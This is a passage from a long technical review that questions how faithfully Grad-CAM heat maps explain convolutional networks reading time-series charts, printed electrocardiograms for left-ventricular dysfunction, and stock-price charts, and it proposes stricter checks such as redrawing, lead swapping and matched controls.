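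From this they infer that a network may respond to features of the drawing, such as the continuity of a stroke or the density of dots, and that a highlight may mark such a feature. They caution that a drop in accuracy shows that the network is sensitive to the mark, not that the mark is irrelevant. Blurring a line also blurs the signal, and a dense patch of dots may correctly show that the values stayed close together.

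A sudden climb that covers 80 rows of pixels appears in a line chart as a tall, nearly vertical stroke and in a scatter chart as two dots with a blank gap between them. A network trained on scatter charts can detect the climb only from the dots and the gap, so its highlight may fall on white space, while the highlight of a network trained on line charts falls on ink. The two maps then look different but mark the same event. Two maps can also highlight the same stretch of time even though one network used the rise and the other used the thickness of the ink.

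Grad-CAM is often too coarse to distinguish these cases. Sooraj and colleagues applied it to the last convolutional layer. In the deeper of the two networks that Venkatesan and colleagues describe, that layer has 8 by 8 positions, each covering 16 by 16 pixels of the picture. If VEIL used this network, a user could not tell whether a highlight marked the edge of a bar or the curve that the bars trace.

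The published maps don't establish whether the highlighted regions depend on chart style. Sooraj and colleagues inspected maps for ten correctly and ten incorrectly classified series per class and style, but the three maps they print show three different datasets, each in a different style. Readers therefore can't compare maps of the same series across styles, and the paper doesn't measure how much the maps change. The evidence that chart style affects the highlights is mostly indirect and comes from the features.

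Details of how a chart is drawn also change what people notice. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (Reda, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding an O among many Qs, which is slow until the letters are made bold. A highlight on the same time steps could therefore look sensible to a user on one chart and strange on another.

### Highlights from networks that cannot classify

An accuracy figure means little unless it is compared with the score from always giving the same answer. *UCR Time Series Classification Archive* (Dau, Keogh and colleagues, 2018) has a table that lists, for each dataset, the error rate from always predicting the most probable class. *UCR Time Series Classification Archive数据集*, a Chinese guide to the archive, reproduces the table.

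Several of VEIL's ordinary networks have exactly the accuracy they would get by giving every test series the same label. The networks for Wine and BeetleFly score 50 per cent on two equal classes, and the one for Beef scores 20 per cent on five. The GunPoint score of 49.33 per cent equals the share of the rarer class. The scores for Herring, ToeSegmentation1, Lightning2 and SonyAIBORobotSurface1 also equal the share of one class. One match could be a coincidence, but with eight, most of these networks probably did give every test series the same label.

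For GunPoint, the problem must have been the training rather than the pictures, because Venkatesan and colleagues reached accuracies of 0.87 to 0.97 on it with single charts of the same size.

Grad-CAM will still produce a colourful map for a network that labels every series "gun". Suppose a small bump raises the score for "gun" from 5 to 6, while the score for "pointing" never exceeds 2. The map may correctly highlight the bump as raising the score, but the label would have been "gun" without it. Rescaling gives the bump the same red it would have in a network whose label depended on it.

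Other networks with chance-level accuracy do predict different classes for different series. A highlight from one of these can be faithful, but what the network used has no reliable connection with the classes. The highlight can help an engineer learn why training went wrong, but it doesn't show a user how drawing a gun differs from pointing a finger.

VEIL's example maps come from the ArrowHead, Earthquakes and PhalangesOutlinesCorrect datasets. The best ordinary networks scored 30.3, 69.1 and 65.2 per cent on these, while always predicting the same class scores 39.4, 74.8 and 61.3 per cent. The ArrowHead and Earthquakes maps therefore seem to come from networks that did worse than always predicting the same class.

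### Training a network to move its highlights

Sooraj and colleagues also tried to redirect the highlights during training, using a method called HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning). The original version rewards a network for producing highlights that match regions people marked as important. VEIL replaces the human marks with the network's own maps:

1. Compute the Grad-CAM map for a chart.
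2. Cover the most highlighted region with a white box.
3. Run the covered chart through the network and compute a second map.
4. Use this second map to guide further training.

Training minimises L = L_cls + λ × L_HINT. L_cls penalises wrong labels, L_HINT penalises the distance between the network's map and the target, and λ sets the weight of L_HINT. The paper also describes the target as a mask derived from "temporal importance annotations", which is hard to reconcile with its statement that the supervision comes from the model.

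The largest reported gain was 38.46 percentage points, on ToeSegmentation2, and the largest loss was 36.00 points, on Computers. The table gives two comparisons for these and other results. The last column shows the range that Venkatesan and colleagues got from ordinary networks using the same chart style but different colour and label settings. They tested on slightly fewer series because they used a fifth of each test set for validation.

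| Dataset and style | Ordinary (%) | Steered (%) | Always the commonest class (%) | Venkatesan and colleagues, ordinary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToeSegmentation2, area | 43.1 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 42–65 |
| Herring, area | 40.6 | 59.4 | 59.4 | 45–50 |
| SonyAIBORobotSurface1, line | 57.1 | 42.9 | 57.1 | 56–74 |
| GunPoint, area | 49.3 | 61.3 | 50.7 | 92–94 |
| FacesUCR, area | 57.1 | 77.7 | 14.3 | 83–87 |
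| Crop, bar | 47.7 | 68.6 | 4.2 | 71–72 |
| Ham, area | 50.5 | 74.3 | 51.4 | 60–67 |
| Computers, bar | 69.6 | 33.6 | 50.0 | 69–74 |

The largest gain was on ToeSegmentation2, where the steered network's score is exactly what it would get by always predicting the more common class. It most likely did so, in which case it learned nothing about the movement. On Herring, the network seems to have switched from always predicting the rarer class to always predicting the more common one, which counts as a gain of 19 points. On SonyAIBORobotSurface1 it seems to have done the opposite, which counts as a loss of 14. Ten of the 31 steered networks have the same score as they would get by always predicting the most common class.

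On FacesUCR and Crop, the steered networks do better than the ordinary networks in VEIL but worse than the ordinary ones that Venkatesan and colleagues trained, so steering may have helped mainly by making up for poor training. Ham is the strongest evidence for the method because the steered network beats both ordinary networks, though the test set has only 105 series.

On the Computers dataset, accuracy fell to 33.6 per cent after steering, far below chance for two equally common classes. Swapping the two labels would give 66.4 per cent, close to the score before steering, so the network apparently still separated the classes but swapped their labels. Sooraj and colleagues conclude from the mixed results that steering is a diagnostic tool but not a reliable remedy.

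A steered map is not automatically better evidence, even where accuracy improves. The target comes from the network's own maps, so it adds no outside knowledge of where the signal lies. A network can also satisfy the penalty by changing its map without changing its decision. In the earlier example of a network that flattens its feature maps, the class score was 1 and the Grad-CAM map was (2, 1). A second feature map, (0, 4), with weights 1 and 0, would contribute 1 × 0 + 0 × 4 = 0, so the score would stay at 1. But Grad-CAM would average the two weights to 0.5 and add (0, 2) to the map, making it (2, 3). The brightest highlight would move from the first position to the second, although the score and its sources would be the same.

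After training has rewarded a network for producing a certain map, its agreement with that map is no longer independent evidence. It would be better evidence if changing the newly highlighted measurements changed the label more often than it did before steering. A control network given the same extra training, but with white boxes placed at random, would also help, because covering parts of a picture can by itself improve a network.

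### Redrawing the series as a check

Users can test how much a highlight depends on the way the series is drawn, but they need a separate network trained on each chart style. A network trained only on line charts may fail on scatter charts because it was not trained on them, and users could then learn little about the signal from its map. For the same reason, a quick test on a single network should stick to small changes, such as a slightly thicker line.

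Each network first has to score higher than a baseline that always predicts the most common class. The comparison should then use series that all the networks label correctly, drawn with the same margins so that a given column of pixels always covers the same time steps. Adding up the scores in each column of a map gives a row of totals for each chart style, and a rank correlation measures how well two rows agree.

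Training two more networks on line charts, from different random starting weights, gives a baseline for comparison. Suppose the line and scatter maps have a correlation of 0.4. If the maps from the two line networks also correlate at only 0.4, the highlights are unstable even when the chart style stays the same, so the style is not clearly the cause of the difference. If they correlate at 0.9, the chart style probably matters. Shuffling the layout of a printed electrocardiogram is a similar control.

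If the maps agree, the highlighted stretch of time is worth examining, but all four networks could still share a bias, for example towards steep slopes. The next step is to replace the measurements in that stretch with plausible values, redraw the series in all four styles, and see whether the networks' labels change. If they change in only one style, the highlight may depend on how that style draws the stretch.

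## Heart failure from printed electrocardiograms: which leads are highlighted

A hospital electrocardiogram shows twelve series, called leads, on one page, each recording the heart's electrical activity from a different direction. Electrodes on the arms and legs supply the six limb leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF), and six electrodes across the chest supply the chest leads, V1 to V6. The standard American page is ten seconds wide and has four columns of 2.5 seconds, with three leads in each. A ten-second recording of a single lead, the rhythm strip, runs along the bottom. V2 and V3 are normally the second and third traces in the third column.

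On a printed electrocardiogram, a highlight can mark a lead as well as a moment. Sangha, Nargesi and colleagues (2023) used Grad-CAM in *Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction From Electrocardiographic Images* to find which leads influenced the output of a network that detects weak pumping by the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber.

### A network trained on four layouts

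Doctors describe the strength of the ventricle by its ejection fraction, the share of its blood it pumps out with each beat. They usually measure it with an ultrasound scan. Sangha and colleagues counted a ventricle as weak if the fraction was below 40 per cent. They collected 385,601 electrocardiograms from 116,210 patients at Yale New Haven Hospital, recorded within 15 days of a scan. Just under 15 per cent came from patients with a weak ventricle.

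The researchers had the measurements as numbers but drew them as pictures, because many clinics have only printed or scanned pages. They drew every recording in four layouts:

- the standard page, with lead I as the rhythm strip;
- the standard page with lead II as a second strip;
- two columns of five seconds, with the limb leads on the left, the chest leads on the right and no strip;
- a shuffled page, with the chest leads in the first two columns and the limb leads in the last two.

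They shrank the pictures to 300 by 300 pixels and trained a convolutional network, EfficientNet-B3, on equal numbers of each layout. Its AUROC was 0.91 on all four layouts. AUROC is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On three layouts not used in training, the AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Unlike several of the chart networks in VEIL, this one can clearly do its task, so its highlights are worth interpreting.

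### One cell, one second

For each layout, Sangha and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps of the 100 patients with a weak ventricle for whom the network's predictions were most confident. The area of leads V2 and V3 scored highest in every layout.

The original maps have 10 by 10 cells, which software stretches to the size of the picture. If the traces fill the page, ten cells span ten seconds, so each cell covers one second, or an entire heartbeat at 60 beats a minute. The QRS spike lasts about a tenth of a second and is three pixels wide, so the map cannot separate it from the P wave before it or the T wave after it.

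The map can show only roughly which lead is highlighted. The standard page has three rows of leads and one rhythm strip, so each lead covers about 2.5 by 2.5 cells. In the two-column layout, six rows share the map's height of ten cells, so each lead is only 1.7 cells high and the colours of neighbouring leads blend. EfficientNet also repeatedly averages its feature maps over the whole picture and uses the averages to rescale them, so any cell can depend on the rest of the page.

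Averaging the maps over patients removes any remaining detail within a beat, because patients' beats fall at different places on the page. Sangha and colleagues laid each average map over one representative electrocardiogram, so any match between a bright patch and a particular wave there is a coincidence.

In *Deep learning prediction of left atrial structure and function from 12-lead electrocardiograms*, Brody, Yogeswaran and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by condensing each recording into one typical beat and giving the network its numerical values. Because the beats line up across patients, highlights averaged over 50 extreme cases can still mark part of a wave. When the network estimated the minimum volume of the left atrium (the chamber that fills the left ventricle), the highlight fell mainly on the falling part of the P wave.

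A larger picture also gives a finer map. In *Image based deep learning in 12-lead ECG diagnosis*, Ao and He (2023) used pictures of 1,600 by 512 pixels and a VGG network, whose last convolutional layer has one cell for every 16 pixels. On a ten-second page, a cell would cover a tenth of a second, about one QRS complex. They report highlights on single waves, such as the slurred start of the QRS complex in Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, a disorder of the heart's electrical conduction. But each cell has a receptive field of 196 pixels, or about 1.2 seconds, so the pattern responsible for a highlight may lie in a neighbouring wave.

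Some newer systems use Grad-CAM maps in ways that need more precision than the maps are likely to have. *Enhancing Explainable Cardiac Diagnosis with Guide-Grounded Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes a ResNet-50 that reads a picture of twelve leads stacked one above the other. The researchers pass its Grad-CAM map to a language model as "primary evidence" for a written report. If the picture has the usual 224 by 224 pixels, the network's last feature maps are only 7 cells high. The twelve leads would share those seven rows, so the map would be a poor basis for naming any one lead in the report.

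Grad-CAM maps usually merge the channels when a network reads the measurements as numbers. Most of the maps in *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) did this. The exception came from a network that treated the recording as a grid of leads and time steps and moved its filters one step at a time.

### Moving the leads around the page

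V2 and V3 lie to the right of centre on the standard page and on the left of the shuffled page, and the bright area moved with them. If Grad-CAM had simply highlighted the middle of the picture, or if the network had relied on a mark at a fixed place, the bright area would have stayed in the same place. Sangha and colleagues describe the consistent result as a control, and it is a strong one because only the position of the measurements changes. It also matters that they trained the network on all four layouts, so none was new to it.

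The control can't rule out the influence of other features that move with the leads. V2 and V3 often have the largest spikes on the page, so a bias towards tall spikes would also make the highlight follow them. The printed lead names move too, and the network requires them to be legible, so some of the highlight may lie on the characters "V2". This label can't distinguish a weak heart from a healthy one because it appears on every page, but the network may use it to find the lead.

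The test is also weaker for vertical position than for horizontal position. If the leads kept their usual order within each column, V2 and V3 were in the second and third rows of every layout. Rearranging the twelve leads individually would be a stricter test.

*X-Beat* (Tahsin, Adarbah and Noore, 2026) shows why maps from a single layout are harder to interpret. The researchers trained networks on 928 electrocardiogram images in four classes. The highlights lay mostly on the traces, which they took as evidence that the best network was not relying on the layout. Masking the centre of the images reduced the network's confidence by 0.599 on average, and masking the borders reduced it by 0.559. They acknowledge that, because the difference is small, the broader image structure may also have influenced the network.

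The masks themselves may also have caused much of the drop. The published averages imply a confidence of about 0.74 before masking and less than 0.2 after either mask, which is below the 0.25 that an even guess among four classes would give. As in the brain-tumour example, masking probably pushed the network towards other classes. Moving the leads avoids this problem because the page stays complete.

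Sangha and colleagues also argue that the highlight suggests a signal originating in the left ventricle, since V2 and V3 face its front wall and the wall between the two ventricles. The layout control doesn't support this inference. Every lead records the whole heart from its own angle, so highlighting a lead on the page doesn't show where in the body the signal originated.

### What an average of confident cases leaves out

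The test set contained 955 patients with a weak ventricle. At the chosen threshold, the network flagged 89 per cent of them, along with 2,469 patients whose ejection fraction was 40 per cent or higher. Each map is based on the 100 clearest cases. If these came from the test set, they make up about 3 per cent of the patients the network flagged.

The average maps therefore don't show what triggered the false alarms. That would be useful to know because, among patients with follow-up scans, 23.5 per cent of those with a false alarm later developed a weak ventricle, compared with 6.8 per cent of those the network had cleared. There is also no average map for patients with healthy hearts. If V2 and V3 were brightest for them too, the highlight would show which leads the network uses in general, rather than where a weak heart looks different.

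Averages can also hide differences between patients. If 60 of 100 maps score 1 on V2 and V3 and 0 on lead I, and the other 40 do the reverse, the average is 0.6 for V2 and V3 and 0.4 for lead I. The averages would be the same if every map had those two scores. A doctor who relied on the average for one of the 40 would look at the wrong lead. Sangha and colleagues checked the individual maps for the standard layout and found V2 and V3 brighter than the rest of the page in most cases, but not all.

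Mori, Fujisaki and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning‐Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Resynchronization Therapy Responders Using Electrocardiogram Data*, trained networks to predict which heart-failure patients would benefit from a pacemaker that makes the ventricles contract in step. Among 36 patients who did benefit, the maps highlighted the chest leads in 13, the limb leads in 16 and both in 7.

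This variety may simply reflect a poor classifier. According to the paper's results table, the two image networks were right for 56.5 and 62.1 per cent of patients on average, while predicting a benefit for everyone would have been right for 64 per cent. (The abstract gives higher accuracies, one of which appears in the table as a different measure.)

*Assessing electrocardiogram changes after ischemic stroke with artificial intelligence* reports another count, from image maps of 360 stroke patients. Of 636 spots that scored above 0.8, 151 (24 per cent) were in V4, more than in any other lead. A single averaged map with a bright patch on V4 would not show that most of the spots were elsewhere.

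### Durations and wave shapes

Sangha and colleagues warn that their heat maps may miss some of what the network used, including the durations of segments and intervals and the shapes of waves. One reason is that changes in these features can be very small. Each column of pixels covers 33 milliseconds, so widening a QRS complex from 100 to 120 milliseconds changes its width by less than one pixel. Grey shading at the edges may preserve some of that difference for the network, but a heat map with one-second cells can't show it.

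The other reason is that a duration has no single location. The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. It is visible in most leads, so if the network uses it, the highlight could fall in any of those leads, at either end of the interval or in between.

Katsushika, Kodera and colleagues, in *An explainable artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram analysis model*, give an idea of what a map might leave out. They analysed how a different kind of model recognised a low ejection fraction and found that it generally relied on combinations of six findings:

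- inverted T waves in I, V5 and V6;
- low voltage in I, II and V4 to V6;
- Q waves in V3 to V6;
- slow activation of the ventricle in I, V5 and V6;
- long S waves in V2 and V3;
- a long QT interval, corrected for heart rate.

Three of these six findings are durations, and only the long S waves are specific to leads V2 and V3. Sangha and colleagues' network may use those S waves, but a reader cannot tell from their map whether it highlights the S waves or something else in the same two leads. Named findings are also easier to teach. After seven cardiologists watched a video explaining the six findings, their accuracy rose from 62.9 to 73.9 per cent.

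### Taking leads away

Training networks on only some of the leads is a more direct way to find out which ones carry information. Khunte, Sangha and colleagues (2023) did this with the same 385,601 recordings in *Detection of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from single-lead electrocardiography*. They kept only lead I, because wearable devices can record it, and gave the network the measurements as numbers.

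| Measure | Whole page, as a picture | Lead I alone, as numbers |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Weak ventricles found | 89% | 91% |
| Other patients wrongly flagged | 23% | 31% |
| Flagged patients who had a weak ventricle | 26% | 21% |

Lead I is a limb lead, so the second network never received V2 or V3, yet its AUROC was almost as high. The loss is clearer in the other rows, where the second network found about the same share of weak ventricles but raised a third more false alarms. Even so, much of the information is available outside the highlighted leads. *Leveraging AI-enhanced digital health with consumer devices for scalable cardiovascular screening* describes another test, in which a model reached an AUROC of 0.88 on Apple Watch recordings.

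*Identifying Ventricular Dysfunction Indicators in Electrocardiograms via Artificial Intelligence-Driven Analysis* (2024) reports a more systematic experiment, with 17,021 recordings from Japan and 401 from Germany. The researchers trained networks on single heartbeats, supplied as numbers, for every possible combination of leads. The paper reports 40,955 combinations, but twelve leads allow only 2¹² − 1 = 4,095. The researchers defined a lead's contribution as the average performance of the networks that received it minus that of the networks that did not.

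Leads I and aVR contributed most in both countries. Every lead helped in the Japanese data, but in the German data the limb leads helped and the chest leads made the results worse. The researchers trained all the networks on Japanese patients and suggest that differences in physique may explain the poor transfer to German patients.

The ranking rests on small differences. In the Japanese data, the average AUROC was 0.847 with one to five leads and 0.852 with ten to twelve. It is also hard to give aVR credit of its own, because the machine calculates it from two other leads:

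aVR = −(I + II) / 2

Any two limb leads determine the other four. Of the 32 possible combinations of the five limb leads other than aVR, 26 contain at least two leads. In 81 per cent of the comparisons, therefore, the network could already calculate aVR from the leads it had. The high contribution of aVR must come from the remaining comparisons or from the network not having to do the calculation itself. The result is better evidence for the limb leads as a group than for aVR in particular.

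The same researchers also gave the network separate parts of each heartbeat, a finer level of detail than Sangha and colleagues' maps can show. In the Japanese data, the AUROC was 0.776 with only the part before the QRS complex, 0.849 with only the QRS complex, and 0.874 with the whole beat, so no single wave accounted for everything the network could learn.

In *A Screening Method for Determining Left Ventricular Systolic Function*, Chiou and colleagues instead found that combining leads V5 and V6 worked best for detecting heart failure.

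### Why the answers differ

Grad-CAM on the full page shows which areas raised one network's score when all twelve leads were available, while training a second network on lead I alone shows how much can be learned from that lead. If V2 and lead I both contain signs of a weak ventricle, the first network may rely on V2 while the second does nearly as well without it. The large spikes in V2 and V3 may also survive shrinking to 300 pixels better than the smaller waves of the limb leads, which would make a network trained on images more likely to rely on V2 and V3.

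The layout might also make lead I look less important than it is. Its rhythm strip on the standard page covers about 25 cells, twice the area of V2 and V3 together. If the strip contributed as much in total as V2 and V3 combined, it would be only half as bright. The strip's size can't be the whole explanation, however, because V2 and V3 were also brightest in the two-column layout, which has no strip.

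The studies differ in other ways too. The Japanese and German researchers counted an ejection fraction below 50 per cent as weak, so they included milder cases than Sangha and colleagues did. Their networks read single beats, which don't show the rhythm from one beat to the next.

One could test whether the Yale network depends on V2 and V3 by replacing those two traces on the pages of patients with a weak ventricle with traces from healthy patients with a similar heart rate, then measuring how far the scores fall. Replacing lead I everywhere it appears, and then V5 and V6, would show how the leads compare within the same network. Sangha and colleagues do not report such a test. If replacing V2 and V3 hardly changed the scores, a doctor could not take the highlight to mean that the diagnosis depended on those leads.

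## Stock price charts: highlighted regions and measurable price features

A highlight on a share-price chart is harder to check against expert knowledge than one on an electrocardiogram, because economists still dispute whether the shape of past prices predicts anything. In *(Re-)Imag(in)ing Price Trends*, Jiang, Kelly and Xiu (2021) drew charts of American shares and trained convolutional networks to predict from them whether each share would gain value, without specifying which shapes to look for. The predictions were more accurate than those from the usual trend signals, and the patterns the networks used were largely distinct from those signals.

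### Three columns of pixels for each day

Each trading day takes up three columns of pixels. A vertical bar in the middle runs from the day's lowest price to its highest, a single pixel on its left marks the opening price, and one on its right marks the closing price. A 20-day chart is 60 pixels wide and 64 high. A line shows the moving average (the mean price over the preceding days), and bars along the bottom show the trading volume.

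The label is "up" if the share's return over the following 5, 20 or 60 days was positive, and "down" otherwise. Özkul (2026) explains in a replication, *Predicting Stock Market Trends Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, that with charts of 5, 20 and 60 days there are nine networks, one for each combination of chart length and return period.

Dixon and Zeng (2024), in *How does Convolutional Neural Network (CNN) predict stock returns?*, rebuilt the networks and sorted shares into ten groups by their predicted chance of rising over the next week. In the top group, the average predicted chance was 64 per cent, but 56 per cent of the shares rose. In the bottom group, the figures were 29 and 44 per cent. Buying the top group and selling the bottom one would have earned 80 per cent a year on paper, because a small advantage adds up over thousands of shares. But even for the most confident predictions,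 a highlight on a single chart explains a label that is wrong 44 per cent of the time.

### Where the maps are bright

*Introduction to “(Re-)Imag(in)ing Price Trends”*, a university guide to replicating that work, describes Grad-CAM as the tool for finding the regions that trigger "up" and "down" predictions. Grad-CAM did not establish which patterns the networks had learned. Dixon and Zeng call the patterns elusive, and Zhu and Zhu (2024), in *Enhancement of Price Trend Trading Strategies via Image-Induced Importance Weights*, object that traders still don't know what the patterns are.

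The network for 5-day charts has two convolutional layers and never shrinks the width of the picture, so each value in its last feature maps covers five columns of pixels, less than two days. A highlight can therefore pick out a day fairly well. But the network flattens its feature maps and then applies a single layer of weights, so HiResCAM would be safer than Grad-CAM.

Zhu and Zhu used ResNets, which average their feature maps, on charts of the 1,800 largest Chinese A-shares. They print maps for one share, Ping An Bank, on one date in January 2015. On the 5-day and 20-day charts, the maps highlight where the price bars cross the moving average. On the 60-day chart, they highlight mainly the latest days, on the right. The "up" maps also emphasise the volume bars, while the "down" maps highlight only the prices. Zhu and Zhu call this difference consistent, but all three charts end on the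 same day, which falls in their training period.

Zhu and Zhu's version of Grad-CAM also guarantees some difference between the "up" and "down" maps. The probabilities of "up" and "down" add up to 1, so anything that raises one lowers the other. Because Zhu and Zhu keep only positive gradients, each feature map can contribute to the "up" map or the "down" map but never to both. A day with features of both kinds can still look bright in both maps, as in the gun-or-pointing example.

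In *Visual Chart Representations for Cryptocurrency Regime Prediction*, Haggett (2025) found that the maps highlighted recent days and large price moves. Haggett took the match with traders' habits as a sign that the network had learned meaningful features. The match makes the maps plausible but is weak evidence that they are faithful. Each asset had only 75 test charts, and what appears to be the same set-up gave AUROCs from 0.734 to 0.849 on Bitcoin in different experiments. On the S&P 500 share index, the AUROC was 0.459, worse than guessing. The maps for that network would be a useful check. If they also highlight recent days and large moves, such highlights are no sign of useful learning.

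*Intraday Decision Support for Traders* measures the highlights on charts of futures contracts. The price panel received 80.7 per cent of the heat and the volume panel 19.3 per cent. Whether this shows a preference for prices depends on the size of the panels. In Zhu and Zhu's charts, prices take up 78 per cent of the height and volume 17 per cent. If the futures charts had the same proportions, a map with evenly spread heat would give 82 and 18 per cent.

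### From a map to weights for days

Zhu and Zhu put their maps to work in trading rules:

1. They average each column of the map from top to bottom.
2. They stretch or squeeze the resulting row to one value per day.
3. They divide by the total, so that the values add up to 1.

These values are the weights for averaging an existing trading signal over the days on the chart. They come from the "up" map if the network predicts a rise, and from the "down" map otherwise. Suppose a signal has the values 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7 on five days. Its plain average is 3. With weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, the average is 4.

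The daily weights are less precise than they look. The ResNet's last feature maps have only seven columns, so each column covers more than eight days of a 60-day chart. The 34-layer version has a receptive field of about 900 pixels, four times the width of the picture, so the evidence behind a day's weight may lie anywhere on the chart.

Zhu and Zhu tested the weights on data from 2021 to 2023, buying the 10% of shares with the highest signal and selling the 10% with the lowest. The table gives Sharpe ratios, which divide the return above that of a safe investment by its volatility. Each trade lasts one day, and the map weights come from 5-day charts. "Shallow network" refers to the type Jiang and colleagues used.

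| Trading signal | Original | Exponential weights | Map weights, shallow network | Map weights, 34-layer ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum (past year's return) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Monthly reversal | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Weekly reversal | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Trend (several moving averages) | 1.54 | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.96 |
| 101 price and volume formulas | 2.60 | 2.50 | 1.91 | 4.51 |

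The ResNet's weights improved every signal. For trades lasting a week the gains were smaller, and weights from 60-day charts made all five signals worse. Zhu and Zhu also chose the best of nine combinations of network and chart length by its results on the test data, which biases its reported performance upward. Trading costs could also take much of the profit, because the best portfolio in the table turned over almost 24 times its value every month.

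### Is a profitable map a faithful one?

Zhu and Zhu regard the profits as evidence that the ResNet extracts valuable information from the charts. That is a reasonable inference about the weights, but the profits don't show that the maps reflect what the network used. Suppose the network relies on the second day's volume, but its map wrongly highlights the last day. If a trading signal works best on its latest value, trading on the wrong map would make money. Trading on a faithful map would lose money if the network relied on a worthless pattern.

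Zhu and Zhu also applied the same weights to a signal computed from news articles. The shallow network's weights raised the news signal's Sharpe ratio from 1.72 to 2.00, close to the 2.04 obtained with the ResNet's weights, but they had lowered the ratio for the 101 formulas from 2.60 to 1.91. Whether a map is faithful to its network can't depend on which signal someone later multiplies by the map.

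Averaging over several days can also help by itself, by smoothing out noise. The exponential weights partly control for this. The printed formula would put 94 per cent of the weight on the latest day, but the turnover figures better fit the usual convention, in which each day gets 6 per cent less weight than the day after it. If so, the weights are close to a plain average over a few days, and smoothing alone accounts for the rise from 0.26 to 0.51 for weekly reversal. The maps then account for at most the remaining improvement.

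A stricter control would give each share the weights from another share with the same prediction on the same day. This would keep both any general preference for recent days and the information in the choice between "up" and "down" weights. If profits did not fall, the individual maps would have contributed nothing to them.

Zhu and Zhu retrained the ResNet on charts with parts left out. Although the 5-day maps had highlighted crossings with the moving average, removing that line raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.68 to 0.77 for monthly reversal and from 0.83 to 0.97 for weekly reversal. Removing it lowered the ratio for the other three signals. As with electrocardiogram leads, retraining without the line doesn't show whether the original network used it.

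### Measuring the price path

Dixon and Zeng averaged the charts instead of using Grad-CAM. They took all the 5-day charts in the group with the highest predicted chance of a rise and counted how often each pixel was white. They also call the result a heat map, but its colours show where prices were, not how much each pixel mattered to the network.

The clearest feature was the last closing price. In the "up" group, it was almost always at the very bottom of the chart, after falling prices and rising volume, while in the "down" group it was at the top. The networks had apparently learned to predict a form of reversal, in which later prices partly undo a sharp move at the end of the week.

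To test this, Dixon and Zeng turned the shapes into numbers. With x₁ to x₅ as the heights of a quantity on the five days, three of their measures are:

| Measure | Calculation | Days involved |
|---|---|---|
| Level | (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅) / 5 | All five |
| Slope | x₅ − x₁ | First and last |
| Curvature | x₅ − 2x₃ + x₁ | First, middle and last |

The measure they stress most compares where the price closed within the day's range on the last day with where it closed on the four days before. Suppose the price closed exactly halfway between the day's low and high on the first four days. On the last day the range runs from 0.1 to 0.5 of the chart's height, and the price closes at 0.1. That is 0.2 below the midpoint, so the measure is −0.2, and the network will tend to predict "up". (The paper's formula uses the distance from the day's low, while the notes to its tables use the distance from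 the midpoint.)

Dixon and Zeng then predicted the network's output with a linear formula containing this measure, the five-day return, and the last day's closing price and volume, each relative to the previous four days. The table shows how much of the variation in the network's output these four measures explain.

| Prediction for the next | 5-day charts | 20-day charts |
|---|---|---|
| Week | 31% | 17% |
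| Month | 24% | 3% |
| Quarter | 11% | 1% |

The paper's conclusion gives 29 per cent for monthly predictions from 5-day charts, but that figure comes from a formula with more than these four measures. Even for weekly predictions, the four measures leave more than two thirds of the variation unexplained, and they explain little for longer charts. Portfolios built on them track the network's trading returns better, accounting for 73 per cent of the variation in weekly returns and 48 per cent in monthly returns.

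Price measures show which property matters at the location a highlight marks. For example, Grad-CAM could mark the last day equally brightly on two charts with opposite predictions. The network predicts "up" on the chart where the price closed at the bottom of the day's range, and "down" on the one where it closed at the top. The highlight doesn't show this difference in closing position. It could equally reflect a large volume or the end of a slope, which, like the QT interval, has no single location.

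A measure's correlation with the network's output doesn't prove that the network computes that measure. The four measures also overlap. Individually they explain 8, 16, 15 and 6 per cent of the variation in weekly predictions, a total of 45 per cent, but together they explain only 31 per cent. Editing the charts could separate their effects. Moving the last day's low and high while leaving its close alone changes where the price closed within the range, but not the five-day return. If the prediction shifts, the network responds to the position within the range. This edit also avoids the need for a fill value, because the result is still an ordinary price chart.

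Averaging all the charts hid a second pattern, a problem that can also arise when highlight maps are averaged over patients. About 24 per cent of the shares in the "up" group had risen during the week on the chart, so reversal can't explain their predictions. When Dixon and Zeng looked only at shares that had risen, the charts with the highest predicted chance of a further rise showed a steady climb, without the extreme last close.

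### Evidence in the scale

Jiang and colleagues traced much of the networks' predictive power to the way they scale the charts, as Dixon and Zeng and *When Price Charts Rhyme* (2026) both report. Every chart stretches from the lowest price in its window to the highest:

height = (price − lowest price) / (highest price − lowest price)

The chart shows the shape of a price movement but not its size, so a share that moved between 100 and 102 can produce the same picture as one that moved between 100 and 150. A close at the bottom of the recent range looks the same whether the share is stable or volatile.

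Like the frequency of a vibration, this scale doesn't belong to any one point on the chart. Suppose the prices on five days are 100, 102, 104, 102 and 101. Their heights on the chart are 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If the third price had been 108, the heights would be 0, 0.25, 1, 0.25 and 0.125. Only the third day's price has changed, but that day stays at the top of the chart while the second, fourth and fifth days move down. If the network's answer changes, a highlight may fall on any of those three days, even though their prices are the same.

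Grad-CAM starts from the finished chart, so it can't show how much scaling the prices helped. Measuring that requires training models with and without the scaling. Prices can also be scaled without drawing a chart. *Do Candlestick Charts Suffice?* (2026) applies similar scaling to the numerical inputs of its non-image models, so that comparing them with an image network doesn't confuse the benefit of drawing a chart with the benefit of scaling.

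Testing a highlight by changing prices and redrawing the chart can also change the vertical scale. If the replaced day had the highest or lowest price, all the other prices move on the chart. A user can redraw the changed chart twice, once with the old scale and once with the new one. The difference between the network's two outputs is the effect of the scale.

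## Artificial series whose decisive features are known

Nobody knows for certain what makes a share price predictable, so nobody can check whether a highlight on a price chart is correct. Researchers therefore build artificial series by adding a pattern to random noise at a recorded position. They then train a classifier on these series and check whether the highlights fall on the pattern. Boniol and colleagues tested dCAM this way.

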